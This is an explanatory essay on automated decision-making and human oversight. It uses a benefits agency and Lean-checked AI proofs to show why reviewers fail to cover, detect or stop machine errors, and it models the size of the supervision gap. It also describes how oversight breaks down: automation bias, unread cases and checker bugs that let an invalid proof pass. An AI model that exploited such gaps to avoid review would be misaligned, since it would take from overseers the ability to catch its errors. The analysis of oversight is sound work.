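# Delegating decisions to AI because they are too complex or too repetitive, and the loss of human supervision that follows

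## What it means to delegate a decision and to supervise it

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that people would otherwise make, such as whom to lend to, which way to send a van or which online posts to take down. Organisations often adopt it because a decision takes more computation than a person can do, or because it is easy but too repetitive for people to tolerate making it. In both cases a person usually still supervises the software, though psychologists and engineers have doubted for more than forty years that people can do this job.

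A benefits agency makes some decisions that are too complex for its staff and others that are too repetitive. Suppose it pays 40,000 claims a month and sends inspectors to visit some of the claimants at home. An inspector can visit 20 addresses in about 2.4 billion billion different orders. No clerk can compare them all, so the agency uses software to plan the routes. Checking income is much simpler, because a clerk only has to compare what the claimant declared with the tax authority's records. But at three minutes a claim, this would take clerks 2,000 hours a month, so the agency uses software for that too.

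The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs an income check much like this one. It uses tax data to verify what claimants report about their jobs and earnings, but still relies on them to report some other circumstances, such as savings and time abroad (DWP, 2025). *A5/2018* (DWP, 2018), a circular to Housing Benefit staff, describes a service that alerts staff when a claimant's earnings or pension change. Before that, DWP looked for undeclared income through bulk matches of tax records.

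### Four ways to share a decision

Delegation means letting a machine settle a decision that a person would otherwise have made, with or without a later check. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, similarly describe automation as a transfer of a subordinate task of thinking or deciding to a computing system by a human who can answer for the result. They call the delegation ideal when every task handed over serves that person's goal as intended, and they think this is rare. In one of their examples, a human resources employee rates job applicants with software. She still formally makes the decision, but she relies on the software even for cases it does not suit, because nobody has trained her in its limits, her managers press her to use it, and she has no time to do otherwise.

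*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, whereas Loi and Spielkamp insist that the choice to delegate remains the person's own act. Because the wrong payment goes out under either definition, the difference matters less for supervision than for deciding who is to blame, where it matters a good deal.

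A machine may only advise, decide subject to a person's approval, decide unless a person stops it, or decide alone. Researchers on automation use finer scales. The best known, from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) and reprinted in Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019), has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and informs the person afterwards, always at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

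| Arrangement | In the benefits agency | Level | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | Software lists claims with odd income; a clerk decides each one | 2–4 | In the loop |
| It decides subject to approval | Software prepares a stop on a payment; nothing happens until a clerk approves | 5 | In the loop |
| It decides unless stopped | The payment stops in two days unless a clerk objects | 6 | On the loop |
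| It decides alone | The payment stops at once; a clerk may learn of it later | 7–10 | Out of the loop |

The terms in the last column became common in the debate over autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch used them in a 2012 report. With a human in the loop, the weapon acts only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself, but a person can abort the action. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and uses force without any human input. Human Rights Watch also counted some on-the-loop weapons as "effectively out-of-the-loop" because human supervision of them was so limited.

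The same slippage can occur in an office. If the agency's software proposes 2,000 stops at once, and two clerks have two working days to object, they can read about 600 cases at three minutes each. Under the agency's rules, all 2,000 claimants have a human on the loop, but about 1,400 of their cases go unread.

A single level of automation can also mislead because a system does several things, each of which may be automated to a different degree. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens considered automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. If the agency automates everything before the choice and leaves the choice to a clerk, the clerk decides based on what the software shows. A high level of automation does not imply high stakes either. Loi and Spielkamp point out that a risk score that only informs a criminal court may deserve more attention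 than the fully automatic translation of foreign company news.

### What supervision consists of

Supervision is a person's ability to see a machine's decision, recognise that it is wrong and stop or undo it in time. Laws and many papers call it oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Partly in response, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) defined oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* around two activities, monitoring and intervening. They consider it effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Monitoring requires the right information to be available and the overseer to notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervening requires a workable action and an overseer who is able to take it.

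An office could in principle measure these conditions with three quantities. Coverage is the share of the machine's decisions that a person reviews. The detection rate is the share of reviewed wrong decisions that the reviewer recognises as wrong. Timely stopping is the chance that somebody halts or reverses a recognised error before it does harm. Supervision prevents harm from a wrong decision only if someone reviews it, recognises the error and stops it in time, so strength in one quantity cannot make up for the absence of another.

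Coverage fails most visibly when staff run short. Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's top official, told MPs at a hearing in the UK Parliament that the department had once had funding to review only 50% of the tax-data alerts on Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone, and had reviewed only that share. Once funded to review them all, staff got through them in a matter of days. Nothing suggests that staff misread the alerts they opened. An unread alert could let an overpayment continue, although Schofield said that overpayments had fallen sharply even when staff reviewed only half the alerts. Coverage can fail less visibly in the imagined agency, where a clerk who opens every alert still never sees the claims that the software passed without one.

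Reviewers can miss errors even when they read every file. Suppose two claimants share a name and the tax data wrongly include one's wages in the other's income. The clerk opens the case, sees an income above the limit and confirms the decision to stop payments. The route planner's errors are hard to detect for a different reason. A route that wastes forty minutes looks much like one that does not, so a supervisor who looks over every route each morning would have to find the better route to tell them apart. Experiments have also shown that people tend to follow a machine's output against other evidence (automation bias) and to watch a reliable machine less closely (automation complacency).

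Timely stopping fails when the clerk spots the mixed-up wages at ten in the morning but the payment run closed at midnight. It also fails when only head office can release the money and takes three weeks to do so. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls the power to make a difference "causal power" and says that a mere observer lacks it. Someone whose stop button is broken, or whose colleagues routinely ignore their objections, has only what the paper calls "pseudo-options".

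Sterz and colleagues add conditions about the overseer's state of mind: enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, which may be impossible if the job is too dull. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A clerk whose bonus depends on clearing the queue may have the knowledge and the authority but still approve cases without checking them properly. The agency could notice this only by measuring the detection rate, which would be low.

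The supervision gap is the set of wrong decisions that take effect because no person saw them, recognised them as wrong or stopped them in time. Its size depends on how often the machine errs as well as on how many errors the reviewer stops. Hardly anyone supervises an automatic gearbox, but it so rarely picks the wrong gear that the lack of supervision does little harm.

### Full supervision and ordinary management

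Full supervision would mean that a person checks every decision, recognises every error and stops it before it does harm. The reviewer would need a way to work out the right answer independently, the time to do so and the authority to overrule the machine. Few institutions supervise their own staff this closely. Before the benefits agency adopted the software, a team leader there might have read one file in twenty.

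Management researchers have names for the obstacles, and Tomašev and colleagues apply several of them to AI. Span of control is the number of workers that one manager can effectively manage, and it varies with the task and the goal. For AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, it is the number that one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The principal-agent problem arises when the person who does the work has different motives from the person who assigned it, and may hold back information. Organisation theorists also describe a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that workers carry out without much thought.

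It would therefore be unfair to hold software to a standard of full supervision that clerks never met. It is more useful to compare the gap before delegation with the gap after it, and either can be larger. Clerks make scattered mistakes, and a clerk who has met the claimant may notice something that no rule covers. A faulty rule in the software affects every claim of the same type on the same night. But such a regular fault leaves a pattern that somebody can find in the totals without reading individual files. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, in which people look at aggregate data over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. For example, a manager who sees that stopped payments have tripled in one town can have the rule corrected. As Gaube and colleagues acknowledge, such work prevents future harm, so claimants who have already lost money need another remedy.

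### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic case against relying on a human monitor. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. In both, an operator monitors automatic controls and has to step in when something goes wrong.

She begins with a designer who thinks the operator is slow and unreliable, and who therefore automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that could not be automated. These tend to be an arbitrary collection, mainly checking that the automatic system is working and calling for help or taking over if it is not.

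Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while someone out of practice may make it swing above and below the target. Knowledge of the plant fades in the same way. An operator at the controls also has a current mental picture of the process, which takes time to form. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop it. Someone who has only been monitoring and must act quickly doesn't have that time. Yet operators have to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which is when they need more skill than usual.

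Monitoring an automated system is hardly easier. Bainbridge argued from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Good automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the resulting trend can no longer be controlled.

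Bainbridge's last difficulty is judging the quality of the computer's decisions. An organisation installs a computer because it decides faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". In the benefits agency, the half-hour limit applies to the income checks and the impossible task to the routes.

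The loss of human supervision grows over time. Bainbridge noted a concern that the people monitoring automated systems in her day were former manual operators, relying on skills that their successors would never acquire. A clerk who planned routes by hand for ten years knows that the ferry does not run in January, but one hired after the software was introduced may not. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training people.

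Bainbridge argued from scattered studies, and later evidence on pilots supports some of her points better than others. Gawron summarises a study of 110 professional pilots in which instructors rated the manual flying skills of those who used automation as weaker. She also describes an experiment in a Boeing 747 simulator, where 16 airline pilots kept their manual control and instrument scan but lost some thinking skills, such as navigating by older radio beacons. Bainbridge's point about knowledge thus holds up better than her point about manual skill. Attention does seem to drift. In another simulator study, 18 pilots reported stray thoughts 21% of the time on uneventful flights and 7% when the flight departed from the plan.

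Offices also differ from plants in pace. Bainbridge's strongest statements are about checking in real time, and she thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. A clerk with a week to study one claim can check it in ways that an operator with ten seconds can't, but few clerks will have that long when there are 40,000 claims a month.

### The links in the claim

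The worry about delegation is that complexity or repetition leads people to delegate decisions, that delegation widens the supervision gap, and that the gap leads to harm. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the next, and any of them may be wrong.

People may also delegate decisions for reasons other than complexity or tedium. An agency may buy route software because it costs less than clerks, and the employee in Loi and Spielkamp's example uses her software because her managers want her to. If such motives dominate, complexity and tedium explain less of the delegation than they seem to.

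Showing that delegation widens the gap requires figures for the clerks as well as for the software. Software that makes fewer errors than the clerks did could narrow the gap even if nobody reads its output. Much also depends on what Tomašev and colleagues call verifiability, the cost and difficulty of confirming that a result is right. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, but open-ended research requires expensive human review or a good deal of trust.

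Whether a gap in supervision leads to harm depends on what the wrong decisions do and whether anyone can undo them. Tomašev and colleagues give drafting an email as an example of a reversible task and sending it as an irreversible one. A bad route wastes an hour of an inspector's time. A payment stopped in error can leave a claimant unable to pay the rent, and a claimant who loses their flat may not get it back when the money arrives two months later.

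## Theory: when a decision is too complex to make, and when it is too complex to check

Computational complexity measures how fast the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. It explains why no clerk at the benefits agency can find an inspector's best route by comparing every possible route. A clerk might still be able to supervise the software that plans the routes, because checking an answer sometimes takes far less work than finding it.

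### Why the steps multiply

In the knapsack problem, someone has to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. The agency faces this problem when an inspector has ten hours left in the week and four investigations to choose from. The hours an investigation takes are its weight, and the money the agency expects to recover from it is its value.

| Investigation | Hours (weight) | Expected recovery in £100s (value) | Value per hour |
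|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 | 5.0 |
| B | 5 | 24 | 4.8 |
| C | 5 | 24 | 4.8 |
| D | 3 | 12 | 4.0 |

The inspector either does or skips each of the four investigations, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible sets, few enough to try on paper. Each additional investigation doubles the number of sets. With 12 investigations there are 4,096 sets, and with 40 there are about a trillion. A computer that tested a million sets a second would need 13 days for 40 investigations and more than 36,000 years for 60.

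When the limit is a small whole number, there is a faster method than trying every set. A computer can go through the investigations one at a time and keep a table of the best value so far for each number of hours from 0 to 10. For 60 investigations it would fill in 660 entries, which takes a fraction of a second. The method becomes impractical when the limit is a very long number, because each extra digit makes the table about ten times larger. A problem with a huge number of possibilities is not necessarily hard, so theorists measure difficulty by how many steps the best possible method would need in the worst case.

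*Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) sets out the usual definitions. A problem belongs to the class P if some method solves every case of size n in at most $kn^c$ steps, where k and c are fixed numbers. If c is 2, doubling the size of the problem roughly quadruples the work. The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution, whether or not it can find one quickly. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a knapsack and finding the shortest route through a list of addresses are both NP-hard.

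### What people and machines do instead

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, argued in the 1950s that people rarely look for the best option, because they lack the information, the time and the computing power. He called this bounded rationality. He said people instead "satisfice", which means they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that reaches that level. An inspector who wants to recover £4,000 might find that A and D should bring in £4,200, and stop looking.

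A common shortcut is to pick the investigations with the highest value per hour first. The inspector takes A, which leaves four hours. Neither B nor C fits, so the inspector adds D, for a total value of 42. But B and C together take exactly ten hours and are worth 48. Although A is worth slightly more per hour than either of them, only a poor investigation fits in the time left after it.

The shortcut can do even worse. In an example from Bossaerts and colleagues, with ten items and a weight limit of 265, picking by value per unit of weight yields five items worth 322, while the best choice is three items worth 375. They grade such problems by how many items a person must place correctly before the shortcut gets the rest right. The inspector's problem has grade one, because the shortcut adds C once B is chosen, and the ten-item problem has grade three. In the laboratory, people's success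 rate fell from about 77% at grade zero to about 7% at grade four.

Computers test far more sets per second than a person can, but the number of sets grows so quickly that they also have to use shortcuts on a large enough problem. An agency that buys software to find the best plan may therefore receive the equivalent of A and D, with no indication that anything better exists.

In practice, current tools can solve or closely approximate many cases of these problems, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Acuña and Parada (2010), in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, explain that this is because really hard cases seem to be rare in practice, and good shortcuts exploit the structure of ordinary ones. Bossaerts and colleagues are less optimistic, pointing out that researchers have examined few kinds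 of real-world case and that many of the cases they did examine were highly complex. The agency can therefore infer little about its own routes from the label "NP-hard" and would have to try the software on them.

### Checking an answer

Suppose the software proposes A and D. A clerk adds the hours, gets nine and confirms that they fit. The clerk then adds the values, gets 42 and confirms the software's total. The plan passes every visible check, but the agency still loses £600 compared with choosing B and C.

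The clerk has checked whether the plan is allowed, which takes one addition per investigation and stays easy even for a list of thousands. Calling the plan the best is a claim about every set the software did not choose. B and C show that ten hours can bring in at least 45, and anyone can check this by adding them up. But no single set can show that ten hours cannot bring in at least 49, so the clerk needs an argument that rules out all 16 sets. For large problems, no known form of argument is always short enough to check quickly.

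Fortnow gives a larger example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). An employee at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. But to check a given list of 300 names, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs.

### P versus NP and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

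Finding the 300 friends may only look harder than checking them because nobody has thought of the right method. The P versus NP problem is whether every question whose solutions can be checked quickly also has a quick method for finding them. If it does, and the method is fast in practice, a computer could find the best set of investigations, and a reviewer could use the same method to confirm that a proposed set was the best. Most researchers expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it. In December 2026 Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

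In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that researchers had regarded separating the two as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a bolder conjecture that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some way of setting n variables to true or false meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. The hypothesis was that in the worst case every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a faster method. Anthropic (2026) reports in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found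 the core of its method with no human input.

The refutation does not give the agency a better route planner. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new method brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, which is the pure form of the route problem, or for Subset Sum, a special case of the knapsack. Even for 3-SAT, the gain appears only at enormous sizes. OpenAI's exponent grows like $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$. With logarithms to base 2 and the unknown constant set to 1, the exponent is about 1,050 for 1,000 variables, so the method is no better than trying all $2^{1000}$ combinations. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) points out that, as far as anyone knows, 3-SAT still takes more than polynomial time, so P and NP may still differ.

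It does make other claims of hardness look less secure. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier on why people believed that certain problems had no faster methods. One reason was that many people had tried to find them and failed, which he said was not mathematical evidence. He had a better reason to think that P and NP differ, because a fast method for one of the hardest problems in NP would give a fast method for every problem in NP, which seems implausible. Nobody has yet proved that finding a solution is harder than checking one, and the belief rests on plausibility arguments like this one and on long experience.

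### Three classes of decision

For supervision, it helps to sort delegated decisions by what it takes to recognise a wrong one.

| Class | Examples | What a reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check | A computer-checked proof; whether a route visits all 20 addresses | Run the check |
| Costly to check | Whether a route is the shortest; a forecast of who will under-report income | Repeat much of the work, or wait for the outcome |
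| No agreed standard | Whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment | Compare the decision with other people's judgement |

A forecast is hard to check even when the calculation behind it is simple. If the software estimates a 70% chance that a claimant will under-report income, the reviewer has to wait for the year's tax records. Even if the claimant reported correctly, that does not show that the forecast was wrong, so the reviewer has to compare hundreds of forecasts with what happened. If the agency stopped the payments in the meantime, some claimants will have changed their behaviour, and the comparison no longer shows how accurate the forecasts were.

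When there is no agreed standard, more time does not help, because two careful reviewers can disagree indefinitely. Bolander (2019), in *What do we loose when machines take the decisions?*, describes a mild version of this problem at LEO Innovation Lab, a Danish company that wanted to train software to recognise psoriasis from photographs. Its human experts disagreed about the correct labels, and some gave different answers when they saw the same picture again. A biopsy might settle a case of psoriasis, but no comparable test can show whether the reason for a decision was good enough. To calculate a detection rate for such decisions, someone must first choose whose judgement counts as correct.

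A single decision can contain all three kinds of question. A clerk can easily confirm that a route reaches every address, but not that it is the shortest. Whether it divides the unpleasant visits fairly among the inspectors is a matter of opinion.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of decisions that are hard to make but easy to check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. A computer generally does the checking because there are so many steps.

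On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. There was no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A person reading one line of the code a second without a break would need more than six months to finish. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

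People still had to make sure that the computer had checked the right thing, even though they did not have to read the proof. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains that someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, and that the code compiles, proves that exact statement and does not exploit a fault in the checker.

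Buzzard illustrates the danger of a wrong statement with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A short, natural-looking version in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement, although nobody could prove it. Buzzard found a different mismatch in about 38 of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so.

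The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had stronger safeguards. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, and experts had vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that its theorem exactly matched the one in Mathlib. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also searched the files for hidden assumptions and found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

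Checking the statement is not always so easy. Buzzard describes the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully.

The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but it passed Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks each step, and a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a checker written independently by another programmer. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced this to two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the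 kernel?*, cited it as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, and wrote that he knew of no case of one catching an error that the main checker had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that a further search had found more faults in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

By October, Lean came with four additional checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler that turns its code into a working program could still make it fail, so the developers wrote a second version in another language. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed both versions, Lean's own kernel, and several checkers by outsiders. A false proof would now have to get past all of them, which is much less likely than getting past two, though nobody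 can quantify this.

Mathematicians thus delegated the search for a proof and almost all of the checking, but they could still catch an error. If a step had been invalid, they would very probably have known within a day. But they gave up understanding the proof, at least for now. Rubinstein's guide to it is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

### Unreadable models and fast decisions

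Besides complexity, unreadable software can make a machine's decisions hard to check. Some software follows explicit rules that people can read. A reviewer at the agency can look up the income limit in the code and confirm that it matches the law, which checks one aspect of all 40,000 claims at once. A neural network has no such line to read, because it stores what it learns from examples in millions of numerical weights. Bolander describes how Instagram's image recognition blocked a picture of Easter simnel cakes as nudity. Nobody could say exactly why, and the engineers could not just add a rule about cakes. They could only train the network on more labelled pictures and hope that this fixed the error. Bolander wrote in 2019, but in 2025 Fortnow still thought that, for the most part, people could study such networks only by looking at their inputs and outputs.

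This matters less when the output is easy to check. Claude is a neural network too, and nobody needed to read its weights to verify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who looks at the blocked picture can see that it shows cakes. It matters more for a forecast or a judgement, where a reviewer who cannot check the result would at least like to examine the reasoning. Even then, the people who previously made the decision may have had little reasoning to show. Bolander mentions Corti's software, which listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Human call-takers could not say exactly which sounds made them suspicious either.

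Speed can prevent people from intervening even when a decision is simple. A car's airbag controller decides within a few hundredths of a second whether to fire the airbag, while a person needs about a fifth of a second to react even to an expected signal. An investigator can check the decision afterwards from the recorded data, but nobody can stop a wrong one in time. People can therefore supervise the controller only by testing it beforehand and correcting its design after failures.

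A decision that is calculated fast does not always have to take effect fast. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could compute 200 million moves a second, but the people watching had minutes to think about the one it played. The benefits agency could let its software assess every claim overnight, then wait two days before stopping any payments. If it doesn't, the lack of time to check the decisions is due to the agency's own procedure.

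### From "too complex to make" to "impossible to supervise"

People can sometimes tell whether a machine has made a decision well even when they could not have made it themselves. This contradicts the argument, of which Bainbridge's "impossible task" is a version, that people cannot check a decision they cannot make. Mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years and then verified a proof in a day. Proofs are unusual because every step can be checked against an exact logical standard, but people can also check decisions they could not make in some of the agency's ordinary planning problems, including the choice of investigations.

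A reviewer can often calculate a limit on how good any plan could be. Suppose the inspector could do part of an investigation and recover a matching part of the money. The best use of ten hours would then be all of A, worth 30, and four hours of B at 4.8 an hour, worth 19.2, for a total of 49.2. No choice of whole investigations can beat this, because all those choices are still available when the inspector can also do parts. The clerk can work out the limit on a calculator without looking at all 16 sets. A and D, at 42, might be up to 7.2 short of the best, so it is worth asking the software to try again. B and C, at 48, are at most 1.2 short. Every value in the list is a multiple of six, so no total can fall between 48 and 49.2, which proves that B and C are the best choice.

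The same calculation for the ten-item problem gives a limit of 380.8. The best possible value may therefore be higher than 375, but by at most 5.8. The limit also shows that the shortcut's 322 could be far too low. Planning software can report such a limit along with its plan, so the reviewer has something to check besides the plan's appearance.

The agency could also apply Simon's idea of "good enough" and ask for any set of investigations that should recover at least £4,500. A clerk can check the answer with two additions. The agency would not know whether it had the best plan, but it did not know that when clerks made the plans by hand either. For routes, it could require the software to beat last month's average travel time per visit. This would catch a plan that wastes a whole afternoon, but would miss one that is only slightly worse than it should be.

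Errors can also be easy to confirm once someone has found them. An experienced inspector who thinks A and D is a poor choice only has to name B and C, and the clerk can do the sum. A second program can also search for improvements, and the reviewer doesn't need to trust it because each improvement is easy to verify. But the plan may still be poor even if neither the inspector nor the program finds a better one.

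These methods all take the figures as given. If the agency has overestimated what B will recover, the clerk's arithmetic will confirm a bad plan. Someone also has to decide whether expected recovery is the right thing to maximise, since an investigation that recovers £3,000 from a family in debt may do more harm than good. Mathematicians similarly had to check that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis. The agency's task is harder because people disagree about what the goal should be.

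The argument that complexity leads to lost supervision is most convincing for large plans where the best available limit is loose. Suppose the software plans 5,000 visits, and the reviewer can establish only that a perfect plan would save between 0 and 30% of the travel time. No quick check can then distinguish an excellent plan from a mediocre one. The reviewer could still confirm that every claimant gets a visit and that no inspector works past midnight, but would have to take the plan's efficiency largely on trust.

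## Theory: how many decisions a person can supervise

Even an easy check takes time, so a reviewer can do only a limited number in a day. How many errors get through depends on how much the AI produces, how often it errs and how well reviewers use their time.

### A formula for the supervision gap

Suppose a machine makes N decisions a day and gets a share e of them wrong, so that it makes N × e errors. Let c be the coverage, d the detection rate and s the chance of timely stopping. If reviewers pick cases at random, they look at a share c of the errors, on average, so supervision stops N × e × c × d × s errors a day. Subtracting these from the total gives the expected number of uncaught errors:

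$$N \times e \times (1 - c \times d \times s)$$

This is the expected size of the supervision gap. Because c, d and s multiply, an office that reaches 80% on each stops only about half of the errors.

The formula holds if reviewers pick cases at random and every error is equally easy to recognise and stop. It also assumes that errors are independent, so one wrong decision does not make another more likely. Real offices break all these conditions, sometimes to their advantage. Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017) uses a similar coverage ratio in an economic model of algorithmic decisions, and simplifies further by assuming that supervisors correct every error they look at.

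### Attention as a budget

Suppose the benefits agency takes over a whole country's claims, and its software now makes 20,000 decisions a day and gets 100 of them (0.5%) wrong. Five reviewers each read cases for six hours a day, at one minute a case. For simplicity, assume the agency can always correct a recognised error before the claimant loses money, so s is 1.

The reviewers have 1,800 minutes between them. At one minute per case, they check 1,800 cases, or 9% of the total. Those cases contain about nine errors. With a detection rate of 60%, the reviewers catch about five, so about 95 of the roughly 100 errors across all cases get through.

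A manager who doesn't want 91% of cases left unread could tell the reviewers to look at every case, which would give them 5.4 seconds for each. If they recognised 10% of errors at that speed, they would catch ten a day, about twice as many as before. Checking every case quickly catches more errors than checking 9% of cases carefully as long as the quick check detects more than 5.4% of errors, since the careful check detects 60% of the errors in the 9% of cases it covers.

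It is hard to guess how many errors a reviewer would catch in 5.4 seconds. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) borrows an assumption from the theory of searching for lost objects: a person who is looking steadily and has not yet found the error is equally likely to find it in each further second. If a minute's search finds 60% of errors, 5.4 seconds would find about 8%. But this leaves out the time it takes to open a file. If opening it takes five seconds, the reviewer has 0.4 seconds left to read, and all five reviewers together would catch less than one error a day.

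The agency catches more errors if it chooses which cases to review. Suppose a risk score ranks the decisions by how likely they are to be wrong, and the top 1,800 contain 60 of the 100 errors. The reviewers now catch 36 errors in the same time. In the formula, c is now the share of errors they look at, 60%, because the cases are no longer chosen at random. But nobody reviews the other 18,200 cases, which contain the remaining 40 errors. If a new kind of error appears and the score ranks it low, the reviewers will miss it unless they also check some cases at random.

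How well an office can target its checks may matter more than small differences in the AI's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

People who choose which decisions to delegate can base that choice only on what they can see. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy et al., 2025) models a person who groups cases that look alike and delegates whole categories without reviewing the results. A driver who lets the car take over on country roads, for example, also delegates the driving on a road with a hidden driveway. The most accurate machine overall may not be the most useful to such a person, because its performance matters only in the categories they delegate.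 Finding the best design is NP-hard in general.

### How a better machine can leave more errors uncaught

Suppose the developers cut the software's error rate tenfold, to 0.05%. In response, the government extends the software to every benefit and has it recheck claims more often, so the volume rises twentyfold to 400,000 decisions a day. The software now makes 200 errors a day instead of 100. The same five reviewers see 0.45% of the decisions and catch about one error every two days.

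| Arrangement | Errors a day | Share of errors looked at | Detection rate | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute a case, at random | 100 | 9% | 60% | 5.4 | 94.6 |
| 5.4 seconds a case, all cases | 100 | 100% | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| One minute a case, chosen by risk score | 100 | 60% | 60% | 36 | 64 |
| Better machine, 20 times the volume, one minute a case, at random | 200 | 0.45% | 60% | 0.5 | 199.5 |

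The volume of decisions does not affect how many errors the reviewers catch. Reading 1,800 random cases a day, they catch 1,800 × e errors, however many cases they leave unread. If the machine errs a tenth as often, they therefore catch a tenth as many errors, and any errors added by a larger volume go uncaught. In this example, the number of uncaught errors rises despite the lower error rate if the volume grows to more than about 9.5 times its original level.

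The agency may still have been right to replace the old software, because the chance that any one decision is wrong and uncaught has fallen from about 0.47% to 0.05%. If clerks used to make the other 380,000 decisions and got 1% of them wrong, the new software prevents thousands of errors a day. But if nobody needed the extra rechecks, the new software has created more errors for little benefit.

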